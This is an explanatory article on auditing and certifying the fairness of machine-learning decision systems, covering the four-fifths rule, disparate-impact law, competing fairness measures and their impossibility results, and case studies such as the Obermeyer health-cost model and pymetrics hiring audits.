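# Certifying the fairness of machine-learning systems through audits

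## What a fairness audit is and what a certificate claims

Employers, banks and public agencies use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. Discrimination law forbids these organizations to treat people unequally because of characteristics such as race or sex, and people who share one of these characteristics form a protected group. A fairness audit is a structured examination of whether a system treats groups or individuals fairly, judged against a stated criterion. The auditee is the company or public body whose system is audited. Some audits end in a certificate, a statement that a named system meets a stated fairness criterion under stated conditions. An auditor usually issues the certificate, but it can also be a mathematical proof.

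Most auditors test a system by gathering data on a set of people and comparing the system's decisions across groups. The resulting number describes the people in that set. Whoever relies on the certificate wants to know how the system will treat future applicants, and much of the difficulty in certifying fairness comes from the difference between the people tested and the people who will apply.

### One employer, 200 applicants

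Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for sales jobs, 100 from men and 100 from women. A model, which here means a program that learned its rules from records of past employees, scores each application from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the applicant would do in the job. The employer sets a threshold of 70, interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, and rejects the rest. Fifty men and 40 women get interviews.

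A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, so the men's rate is 50% and the women's is 40%. Subtracting one from the other gives a parity gap of ten percentage points. Dividing a group's rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio:

women's impact ratio = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

The gap and the ratio can tell quite different stories. Had only five men and four women advanced, the ratio would still be 0.8, but the gap would be one point. (Auditors have other measures too, some of which take account of who could actually do the job.)

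The figure 0.8 matters because of a US rule of thumb. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job-discrimination law, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule that is neutral on its face. The employer's ratio is exactly 0.8, which falls in neither category. If the employer had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78, and with one more it would be 0.82.

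The drafters treated the line as approximate. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of the job-matching service of Barcelona's city council, Galdón-Clavell (2026) uses 0.80 as a practitioner's benchmark and states that it is not a legal determination. She adds that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent number.

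### Treatment, impact and the job itself

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the impact ratio cannot be used to determine which one occurred. Disparate treatment means that someone fares worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a model takes points off because an applicant is a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls harder on one group and the employer cannot justify it. A model that ignores sex but rewards an unbroken work history may have a disparate impact if more of the women have taken career breaks. Given the same applicants, either model could advance 50 men and 40 women, which would produce the same impact ratio.

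The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Court held that good intentions did not make the practice lawful.

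*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out how such a claim now proceeds. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity, which is the only step for which an impact ratio is evidence. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. In the example, the rejected women would point to the model and its ratio, and the employer would bring evidence that high scorers sell more. The women might then answer with a version of the model that disregards career breaks and predicts sales just as well.

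Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A tool can do well on the ratio and fail this test completely. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that résumé screeners can look neutral because they are bad at the task, an effect it calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". In the extreme case, a model that tossed a coin for each applicant would advance men and women at nearly equal rates but give the employer no information about any of them.

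The legal basis for all this is disputed. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied existing requirements to adverse impact from AI selection tools. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they push employers into race-based decisions. It reads disparate-impact liability as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has for years treated the statute's two provisions as enforceable side by side, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even if the guidelines are rescinded,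 employers have reason to keep computing the ratio because, as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, disparate-impact liability does not depend on them.

### Who audits, and what they can see

The employer could have its own staff run the comparison (an internal audit), pay an outside firm to do it (a commissioned audit), or be audited by someone acting independently. The last two categories can overlap. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls an auditor independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit but rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. Safeguards could include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by the government. Without such safeguards, the paper counts an outside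 contractor's work as internal. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit and work under such safeguards. All six authors work for BABL AI, a company that performs algorithmic audits, so they have a stake in the view that a paid auditor can be independent.

Some audits fall in between. In 2021 an outside team audited pymetrics, a company that trained a separate candidate-screening model for each client. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) recounts that pymetrics employees introduced the auditors to the system and helped them with the code, and that the auditors then reached their judgement without the company. The auditors called this a "cooperative audit". They concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations we state", so reporting only that it "passed" leaves out part of the verdict. Funding can also limit what an audit covers. The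 funding conditions of the Barcelona audit restricted it to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell flagged possible privacy and governance risks without measuring them.

Auditors also differ in whether they test the system directly or check evidence that the auditee has produced. Lam and colleagues prefer checking, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because people who run the tests may be too close to the work to judge their own rigour. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. This is a large concession, because the auditee has the most to gain from a pass and supplies the evidence under their preferred method.

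An auditor with black-box access can submit applications to the model and see its outputs, but not its internals. This is enough to compute an impact ratio, but usually not to explain it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. Its *Auditing algorithms* (2022) says that tests of outputs can expose a problem but do not generally show why it exists or how to fix it. It suggests using such tests as a first step before a technical audit, in which the auditor inspects the code, the training data and the objective that the developers set for the model. An auditor with that access to the employer's model might discover that it deducts eight points for a career break. Galdón-Clavell cites Casper and colleagues (2024), who argue that a rigorous audit needs access to internals and also to "outside-the-box"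 material, such as how an organisation developed the system and how it uses it.

In Barcelona the auditors obtained five years of operating records, about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. But TalentClue, the vendor of the search platform, did not disclose its matching and ranking logic to them or to the agency that used the platform every day. Of the records, 24.0% lacked the candidate's gender, and none contained skills or work experience. The auditors could therefore count who reached a shortlist, but could not check whether equally qualified men and women reached it equally often. Commercial auditors also struggle to get access, especially when a third party built the client's system. Some have responded by seconding staff to the client or by getting access written into procurement contracts, according to interviews for the DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024).

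Even when an auditor has full access to the model, the result depends on whose applications the auditor runs through it. The audit population is the people or cases behind the test data, and the deployment population is the people or cases on which the system actually decides. Suppose the employer's 200 applicants all wanted sales jobs in one city, and the employer then uses the model for warehouse jobs across the country. In this new pool, 50 of every 100 men might still advance but only 30 of every 100 women, because more of the women have career breaks. The ratio would then be 0.6, even though the model hasn't changed and the auditor's arithmetic was correct.

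### Taking apart "this system is certified fair"

In full, the claim for the employer's model would have to be roughly that version 3.1, with the threshold at 70, gives women an impact ratio of at least 0.8 relative to men among people who apply for sales jobs at this company from January to June 2026, with 95% confidence. The certificate therefore has five parts: a system version, a criterion, a population, a period and a level of confidence. A problem with any one of them can make the certificate unreliable for the reader, even if the other four are sound.

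The version is the easiest to lose track of. Developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and the DRCF warns that the old performance figures may not hold after retraining. Some models also retrain on each user's device, so there is no single version to certify. The threshold is also part of the version. If 20 men and 12 women score 80 or more, an employer who raises the threshold from 70 to 80 lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.6 with the same model and applicants.

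The more common problem with the criterion is that a system meets it but is unfair in some other respect. A ratio comparing women with men does not measure differences by race or age, and the coin-tossing model would easily satisfy it. The population can also be a problem, as the warehouse jobs example shows. The regulators add that a certificate covers only particular uses of an algorithm, because other uses bring other risks.

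A certificate can go out of date even if the organisation keeps the same procedure and the same kind of applicants. In Barcelona the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An auditor who had looked only at 2017 would have reported a disparity five times as large as the one in 2022. In other organisations the gap could just as easily widen, so the DRCF suggests a time limit on a certificate's validity.

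The confidence level accounts for chance. The ratio of 0.8 is exact for these 200 applicants but only an estimate for the next 200. With another 100 women of the same kind, 35 or 45 could easily have advanced by chance, making the ratio 0.7 or 0.9. A careful auditor could not use a measured ratio of exactly 0.8 to certify "at least 0.8 with 95% confidence", because the true ratio is about as likely to be below 0.8 as above it.

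### Assurance or advice

Someone also has to choose the criterion. Two honest auditors could disagree about the employer's 0.8, one passing it because it is not less than four-fifths and the other failing it because it is not more. If each auditor is free to pick the rule, the groups and the data, a pass means little to an outsider. For this reason, the DRCF wrote in the 2022 discussion paper that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Advice can still be worth paying for, since the employer may learn about the career-break problem and fix it. But a rejected applicant or a regulator cannot rely on the result without redoing the work.

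Lam and colleagues propose a remedy called a criterion audit. Before testing begins, the requirements of a law or standard become a public list of criteria, each specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on whether the evidence satisfies it. Accredited auditors then apply the list and publish at least part of the result. Lam and colleagues developed such a list for New York City's law on hiring tools. The method makes auditors' verdicts comparable, but the criteria themselves may still be poor.

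The UK regulators were more cautious about certification. A regulator that relies on approved private auditors can cover more systems but gives up some control. They thought a certificate would guarantee compliance only if the regulator had agreed to trust the auditor's verification. They described the paper as a contribution to debate, not a statement of policy.

They have returned to the subject three times since, without revising the 2022 view. For the 2024 review the DRCF interviewed firms that sell these services, and most still wanted well-defined, universally accepted standards. Some warned that standards turn into box-ticking without enforceable regulation behind them. The DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025) defines the terms more precisely. Assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, while an audit determines whether a firm complies with laws, industry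 standards or internal policies. Including internal policies lets an auditor find a firm compliant with rules it wrote itself. The same article reports that the data-protection regulator had carried out voluntary audits of organisations that develop or provide AI recruitment tools, and had found considerable room for improvement in data-protection compliance and in the management of AI risks. In April 2026 the DRCF (2026) announced further sessions of a group in which regulators share auditing skills. The group still planned to consider, among other topics, certification and accreditation for systems and their auditors.

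## Turning fairness into something measurable

An auditor can check whether an impact ratio exceeds 0.8, but nobody can observe fairness directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a term from the social sciences and call fairness a construct, meaning an abstraction that researchers can only infer from things they observe. Socioeconomic status is another construct. To measure a construct, someone has to decide what it means, choose data to stand in for it, and write a formula that connects the two. The resulting measure usually misses part of what the construct means. If researchers measure socioeconomic status by income alone, a wealthy artist with a small income ranks near the bottom.

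Fairness is also difficult to measure because people disagree about what it is. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, and the six below cover the main moral positions.

### Six measures and the views behind them

In the warehouse example, the employer's model advanced 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Suppose the employer also knows which applicants would have done the job well, including those it rejected.

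| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed, would do well | 40 | 24 |
| Interviewed, would not do well | 10 | 6 |
| Rejected, would do well | 10 | 6 |
| Rejected, would not do well | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

A stands for an applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well, and Ŷ = 1 means the model selects the applicant. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) is then the share of men the model selects.

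Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women)

The rates here are 50% and 30%, so the model fails. The four-fifths rule is a more lenient version of the same test. The test reflects the moral view that groups should share an opportunity equally, whatever the records show about differences between them. This view appeals most to people who think that past injustice produced those differences. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), the drawback is that an organisation may have to treat very similar people differently because of their group, which the law sometimes prohibits.

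Equalised odds compares the groups separately among people who would do well and people who would not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = women), for y = 0 and y = 1

This amounts to equal error rates. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of capable applicants whom the model rejects, is 20% for both men (10 of 50) and women (6 of 30). The false positive rate (FPR), the share of unsuited applicants whom it selects, is 20% for men (10 of 50) but only 8.6% for women (6 of 70). The model therefore fails, because it selects unsuited men at more than twice the rate of unsuited women. It would pass a weaker measure, equal opportunity, which covers only capable applicants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* connects error-rate measures with a duty of equal care, which requires a decision-maker to worry as much about mistakes that affect one group as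 about those that affect another.

Predictive parity reverses the question and asks how many of the selected people would do well:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = men) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = women)

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). It is 40 of 50 for men and 24 of 30 for women, or 80% for both, so the model passes. Calibration extends the requirement to every value s of the score S:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = men) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = women)

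A stricter version also requires the share to equal the score, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70 would do well. Under both measures, a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. According to the encyclopedia, Hedden, a philosopher, regards the stricter version as the only statistical measure that fairness requires. Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. A cruder problem is that a model could be perfectly calibrated for these applicants while deciding by sex alone, if it gave every man a score of 50 and every woman a score of 30.

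Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares people and not groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 for i) ≈ P(Ŷ = 1 for j) whenever d(i, j) ≈ 0

Here d measures how different applicants i and j are for the purposes of the job. On this view, like cases deserve like treatment. But someone has to choose d. Two applicants may have identical skills, but one took three years off to raise children, and the formula does not determine whether they are alike. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that similarity is as contested as fairness.

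Counterfactual fairness asks what would have happened to the same person in another group. For a woman with record x, it requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 had she been a man | x) = P(Ŷ = 1 as a woman | x)

The left side changes her sex and everything in her record that depends on it. A model that deducts points for career breaks can fail this test even if sex is not one of its inputs, because as a man she might have had no break. The test reflects the view that nobody should fare worse because of group membership, whether it acts directly or through its effects on a person's life. Applying it requires a causal model of those effects, and Kusner and Loftus (2020) concede in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal models can fit the same data. Deleting sex from the data is no substitute for the test, because a model can reconstruct sex from many features that are each only slightly correlated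 with it, as the textbook chapter *Classification* shows.

The measures also require different evidence. An auditor can compute demographic parity from decisions alone. Predictive parity requires outcomes for the people selected. Equalised odds also requires outcomes for rejected applicants, whom the employer never saw at work.

### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute about these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that defendants labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend regardless of race. Both calculations were correct, but ProPublica was comparing error rates while Northpointe was using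 predictive parity.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were bound to occur together. Consider a group of N people with base rate p, which is the share for whom Y = 1. The model misses a fraction FNR of them, so it correctly selects pN × (1 − FNR). For every correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people for whom Y = 0 gives the false positive rate:

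FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds for any model. If PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups, as in the hiring example, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the false positive rate is 0.20. With a base rate of 0.3, the first factor is 3/7, so the rate is about 0.086. Changing the model can make the two false positive rates equal only if it also changes PPV or FNR for at least one group.

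The employer could equalise the false positive rates by interviewing eight more unsuited women. Then only 24 of the 38 women interviewed, or 63%, would do well, against 80% of the men, so predictive parity would fail. Demographic parity would require interviewing 50 women instead of the original 30. Even a model that found all 30 capable women would have to include 20 unsuited ones, so its PPV for women would be 60%.

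Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differ, a tool with predictive parity must also differ between the two groups in its false positive rate, its false negative rate, or both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores between 0 and 1. They set three conditions: strict calibration in each group, the same average score u in both groups among people with Y = 1, and the same average score v in both groups among people with Y = 0. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p = pu + (1 − p)v, or p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. This equation can hold for two groups with different base rates only if u = 1 and v = 0, so the three conditions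 are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They did not recommend one condition over another, and they noted that the result applies equally to human decision-makers.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Each criterion compares the groups' averages of one quantity. Two groups whose data differ at all can match on every listed quantity and still differ on an unlisted one, even when their base rates are equal. The theorem treats any difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, which is too broad. If men and women choose different fonts for their résumés and the model ignores fonts, no applicant has grounds to complain about the difference. Still, checking five criteria gives an auditor no basis for a claim about a sixth. According to the paper, the largest difference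 the checks could miss shrinks as an auditor adds well-chosen criteria.

### Living with the conflict

One reply is that exact equality isn't necessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for models whose false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV all differed only slightly between groups. They found many such models, including in experiments on five real datasets, even where base rates differed moderately. The models were often easier to find when there were fewer places to fill. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but they had not explored how much room this leaves for approximately fair models.

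The amount of room depends heavily on the tolerance. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both groups, the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39% would give false positive rates of 20.8% and 12.8%. This eight-point gap passes with a tolerance of ten points and fails with five, and Bell and colleagues think either tolerance may be acceptable, depending on the use. So the reply eases the mathematical conflict but gives whoever sets the tolerance considerable power over the verdict. It also matters whether the rates are compared by difference or by ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that one measure may miss possible discrimination that the other would reveal.

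The other main reply is to choose the measure by context, starting with whom each mistake harms. If a school uses a model to offer tutoring, a false negative leaves a struggling student without help, so the false negative rate deserves most attention. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates a natural goal in hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. This advice is sensible, but it does not settle which measure to use. In the user study *I think this is fair* (2025), 20 participants often switched measures from one feature of a system to another. Across all participants, the most frequent choice was counterfactual fairness (31 times), followed by a custom definition (28 times).

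Laws rarely help with choosing a fairness measure. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that regulations require hiring tools to be fair without specifying a definition. Vendors of different components can then each satisfy a different measure while the assembled system satisfies none. The paper recommends that vendors disclose the measure they optimise for and that auditors verify the combined system. Disclosure would at least let readers notice when a vendor has chosen a measure that favours its own product.

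Jacobs and Wallach argue that the whole dispute is about values. Predictive parity and equal error rates measure different ideas of fairness, and Jacobs and Wallach think that stating the choice between them in mathematics hides it from the people it affects most. This seems right about COMPAS. More data could not have shown whether ProPublica or Northpointe had the correct measure, because they disagreed about which injustice matters more.

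### Testing the measure itself

An auditor who has settled on an idea of fairness still has to check whether the number captures it. Jacobs and Wallach offer two tests from the social sciences. One is reliability, which means that a measure gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. They cite a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, calculated from his students' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. An auditor whose impact ratio moves from 0.7 to 0.9 between audits also has to ask whether the measure is unreliable, though sometimes the treatment really has changed.

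Construct validity means the measure captures what it is supposed to capture. The paper distinguishes seven aspects of it. A measure should look plausible (face validity) and include everything relevant and nothing else (content validity). It should agree with established measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not track something else by accident (discriminant validity). It should also predict related facts that did not go into it (predictive validity) and support reasonable hypotheses about the subject (hypothesis validity). The consequences of using it should be acceptable (consequential validity).

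COMPAS looks plausible, but what it measures doesn't fully match reoffending. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest. An auditor who compared COMPAS with another tool built on arrests would be falsely reassured by their agreement, because both tools would share this flaw. The same objection applies to the base rates of 51% and 39%.

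### The model that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a flaw of this kind in a widely used commercial model. US health systems use the model to find patients who need extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The health system in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment in its extra-care programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the model, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year.

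The researchers had the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the cost predictions were accurate for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care later cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The score could predict costs accurately and still understate how sick Black patients were because their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and childcare, to how the health system treats Black patients, and to how much those patients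 trust it.

To estimate the effect, they simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those identified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost had a smaller effect, raising the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. Doctors corrected little of the problem, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

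The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it then tried having the model predict a combination of health and cost, without changing the training method or the fairness measure. At equal scores, the number of additional chronic conditions among Black patients fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

An auditor who accepted cost as the target would probably have passed the original model. It was well calibrated for cost, and equalised odds would have tested only whether it found expensive patients equally well in both groups. Demographic parity would have misled the auditor. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the model selected, so white patients had an impact ratio of about 0.63, which the four-fifths rule, applied mechanically, would have flagged as possible adverse impact on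 white patients. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared scores with illness, a test of what Jacobs and Wallach call predictive validity.

Hiring models can have the same problem, because they often learn from supervisors' ratings, which reflect race and gender biases. If supervisors underrate women, the 30% base rate for women in the warehouse example is too low. The model could then pass predictive parity on the employer's records while wrongly rejecting capable women. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues appeared to reach parity on the usual measures after resampling hiring data to equalise the base rates. But a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from experiments on hiring discrimination.

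### Should an audit judge the purpose?

Some critics want auditors to go beyond the target and ask whether the system should exist. Kusner and Loftus write that a more accurate model for predictive policing would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about the criminal legal system, and that such models can hide structural problems. Jacobs and Wallach argue that an organisation should not use measurements whose consequences would compromise values it wishes to uphold. A certificate labels a system "fair", and they fear that organisations will adopt systems with that label without further scrutiny.

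The opposing view follows from the criterion audits that Lam and colleagues propose, in which every requirement must be specific enough for an auditor to give an unambiguous opinion. A requirement that the use of prediction be legitimate does not meet that standard. An auditor who opposes pretrial detention and one who supports it could examine the same risk tool, agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts, so the certificate would mostly reflect the auditor's own views. Construct validity poses a milder form of this problem, since Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is always a matter of degree.

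Much of the disagreement goes away if auditors separate a system's target from its purpose. Evidence can show whether cost is a good stand-in for medical need, as it did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for hospital readmission models, already includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A criterion could require the auditee to state the system's purpose and target, and require the auditor to compare the two, group by group, against at least one independent measure. The health model would have failed this criterion. But legislators, unlike auditors, have a mandate to decide whether a state should detain people on the basis of a prediction.

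Testing the target requires more data than testing the model's decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues could link scores to diagnoses and blood tests, which few auditors can do. The independent measure may also be flawed. Doctors diagnose chronic conditions only in the patients they see, so a count of diagnoses probably understates illness among people with poor access to care. An auditor who cannot get suitable data can still name the target in the certificate and state that nobody has tested it.

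## Which decisions and which groups are counted together

An auditor who has chosen a measure still has to decide which decisions to include. An employer that fills several kinds of job can compute one impact ratio for all of them or a separate ratio for each, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions. The choice of groups also matters because a model can treat women and Black applicants well on average and still reject most Black women.

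### One ratio for all jobs, or one for each

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applicants for warehouse and finance jobs. Each type of job gets 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 250 (50%) | 350 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

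Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. The group B applicants whom the model rejected for finance jobs don't benefit from that average, because they never applied to the warehouse.

Pooling can also produce a disparity that neither job has. Suppose the model selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their group. If each group has 1,000 applicants, and 800 of group A's apply for warehouse work while 800 of group B's apply for finance, the model selects 520 people from group A and 280 from group B. The pooled ratio is then 0.54, although the ratio for each job is 1.0. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. So neither a pass nor a failure on the pooled ratio shows whether the individual jobs would pass.

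### How pymetrics checked its models

The screening company pymetrics had passed its cooperative audit and its own analysis, which pooled the jobs, before other researchers analyzed the jobs separately. Job applicants play short online games that measure traits such as attitude to risk. To build a model, pymetrics has at least 50 of a client's successful employees play the same games, then trains the model to tell them apart from other people in its database.

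In its marketing, pymetrics (2023) promised to "proactively debias" each algorithm. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the developers did this by fitting models on different sets of game features, without using race or sex. They then tested each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had disclosed their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. If a model failed the four-fifths rule, they tried another set of features, and if no model passed, pymetrics deployed none.

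Wilson's team at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid before seeing the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the university team kept control of the methods and results. The auditors received the working files for seven completed models, but the training and test data for only one.

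The auditors found that the code computed the impact ratio correctly and that no model used race or sex as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the code's checks by manipulating the employee data, but the code flagged or corrected the result. The software did not stop developers from uploading an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors thought reasonable. They also worried about missing data, because some groups skipped more of the games than others and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. Other ways of filling the gaps made little difference to the impact ratio.

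The "passed" verdict covered the checks that pymetrics made before deployment. By agreement, the auditors did not question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They could not establish that the bias group resembled the people who would apply for any particular job. The company said that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. This partly reassured the auditors, but they did not audit the retesting.

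Researchers at pymetrics later published their own analysis of the models in use. They found no group differences that would prompt scrutiny under US law, but they reported only aggregate results.

### The same vendor, position by position

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of pymetrics' records, covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each application, the data include the model's score and whether it recommended the applicant. The researchers count an application without a recommendation as a rejection, because it is unlikely to reach a human reviewer. pymetrics shared the data voluntarily and could remove confidential information from the paper, but could not change or block the findings.

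The researchers first pooled the data from all positions, and all groups passed. They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
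| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction for multiple tests | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 82 | 47 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions left after correction | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants are 10.62% of those tested, but they received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications because some of them drew very many applications. That share includes successful applications, so it does not measure how many the models wrongly rejected. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced, or 7.45% of all the applications they made. The equivalent number for Asian applicants is 29,320. Counted by person, 30.70% of Black applicants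 applied to at least one of the 82 positions. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications.

The summary explains the gap between the pooled and separate results with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Bana has said they found roughly this pattern, but the published figures suggest a less symmetrical one. Only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so large disparities in opposite directions seldom cancelled out. It seems that positions with small disparities more often diluted those with large ones. Grouping positions by occupation hid the disparities almost as much as pooling all positions did. In computing and mathematical jobs, for instance, the overall ratio for Black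 applicants was 0.81, although one position in six showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which the overall ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8.

Bommasani and colleagues call the pooled analysis an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the federal guidance, which is meant to identify discrimination by a single employer. Their criticism seems right, at least for US jobs. Bana also objects that some positions in the earlier analysis were overseas and perhaps outside US law, but the same objection applies to the new study, since the most common city in its data is London.

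### Small positions, many tests and missing data

Separating the positions can leave groups too small to give stable ratios, so Bommasani and colleagues followed federal guidance and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, the tests covered only 44% of the positions. Under such a rule, an employer could avoid scrutiny entirely by dividing its hiring into many small positions. An auditor can address this by comparing the groups within each small position and then adding up the differences, though differences in opposite directions would still cancel out.

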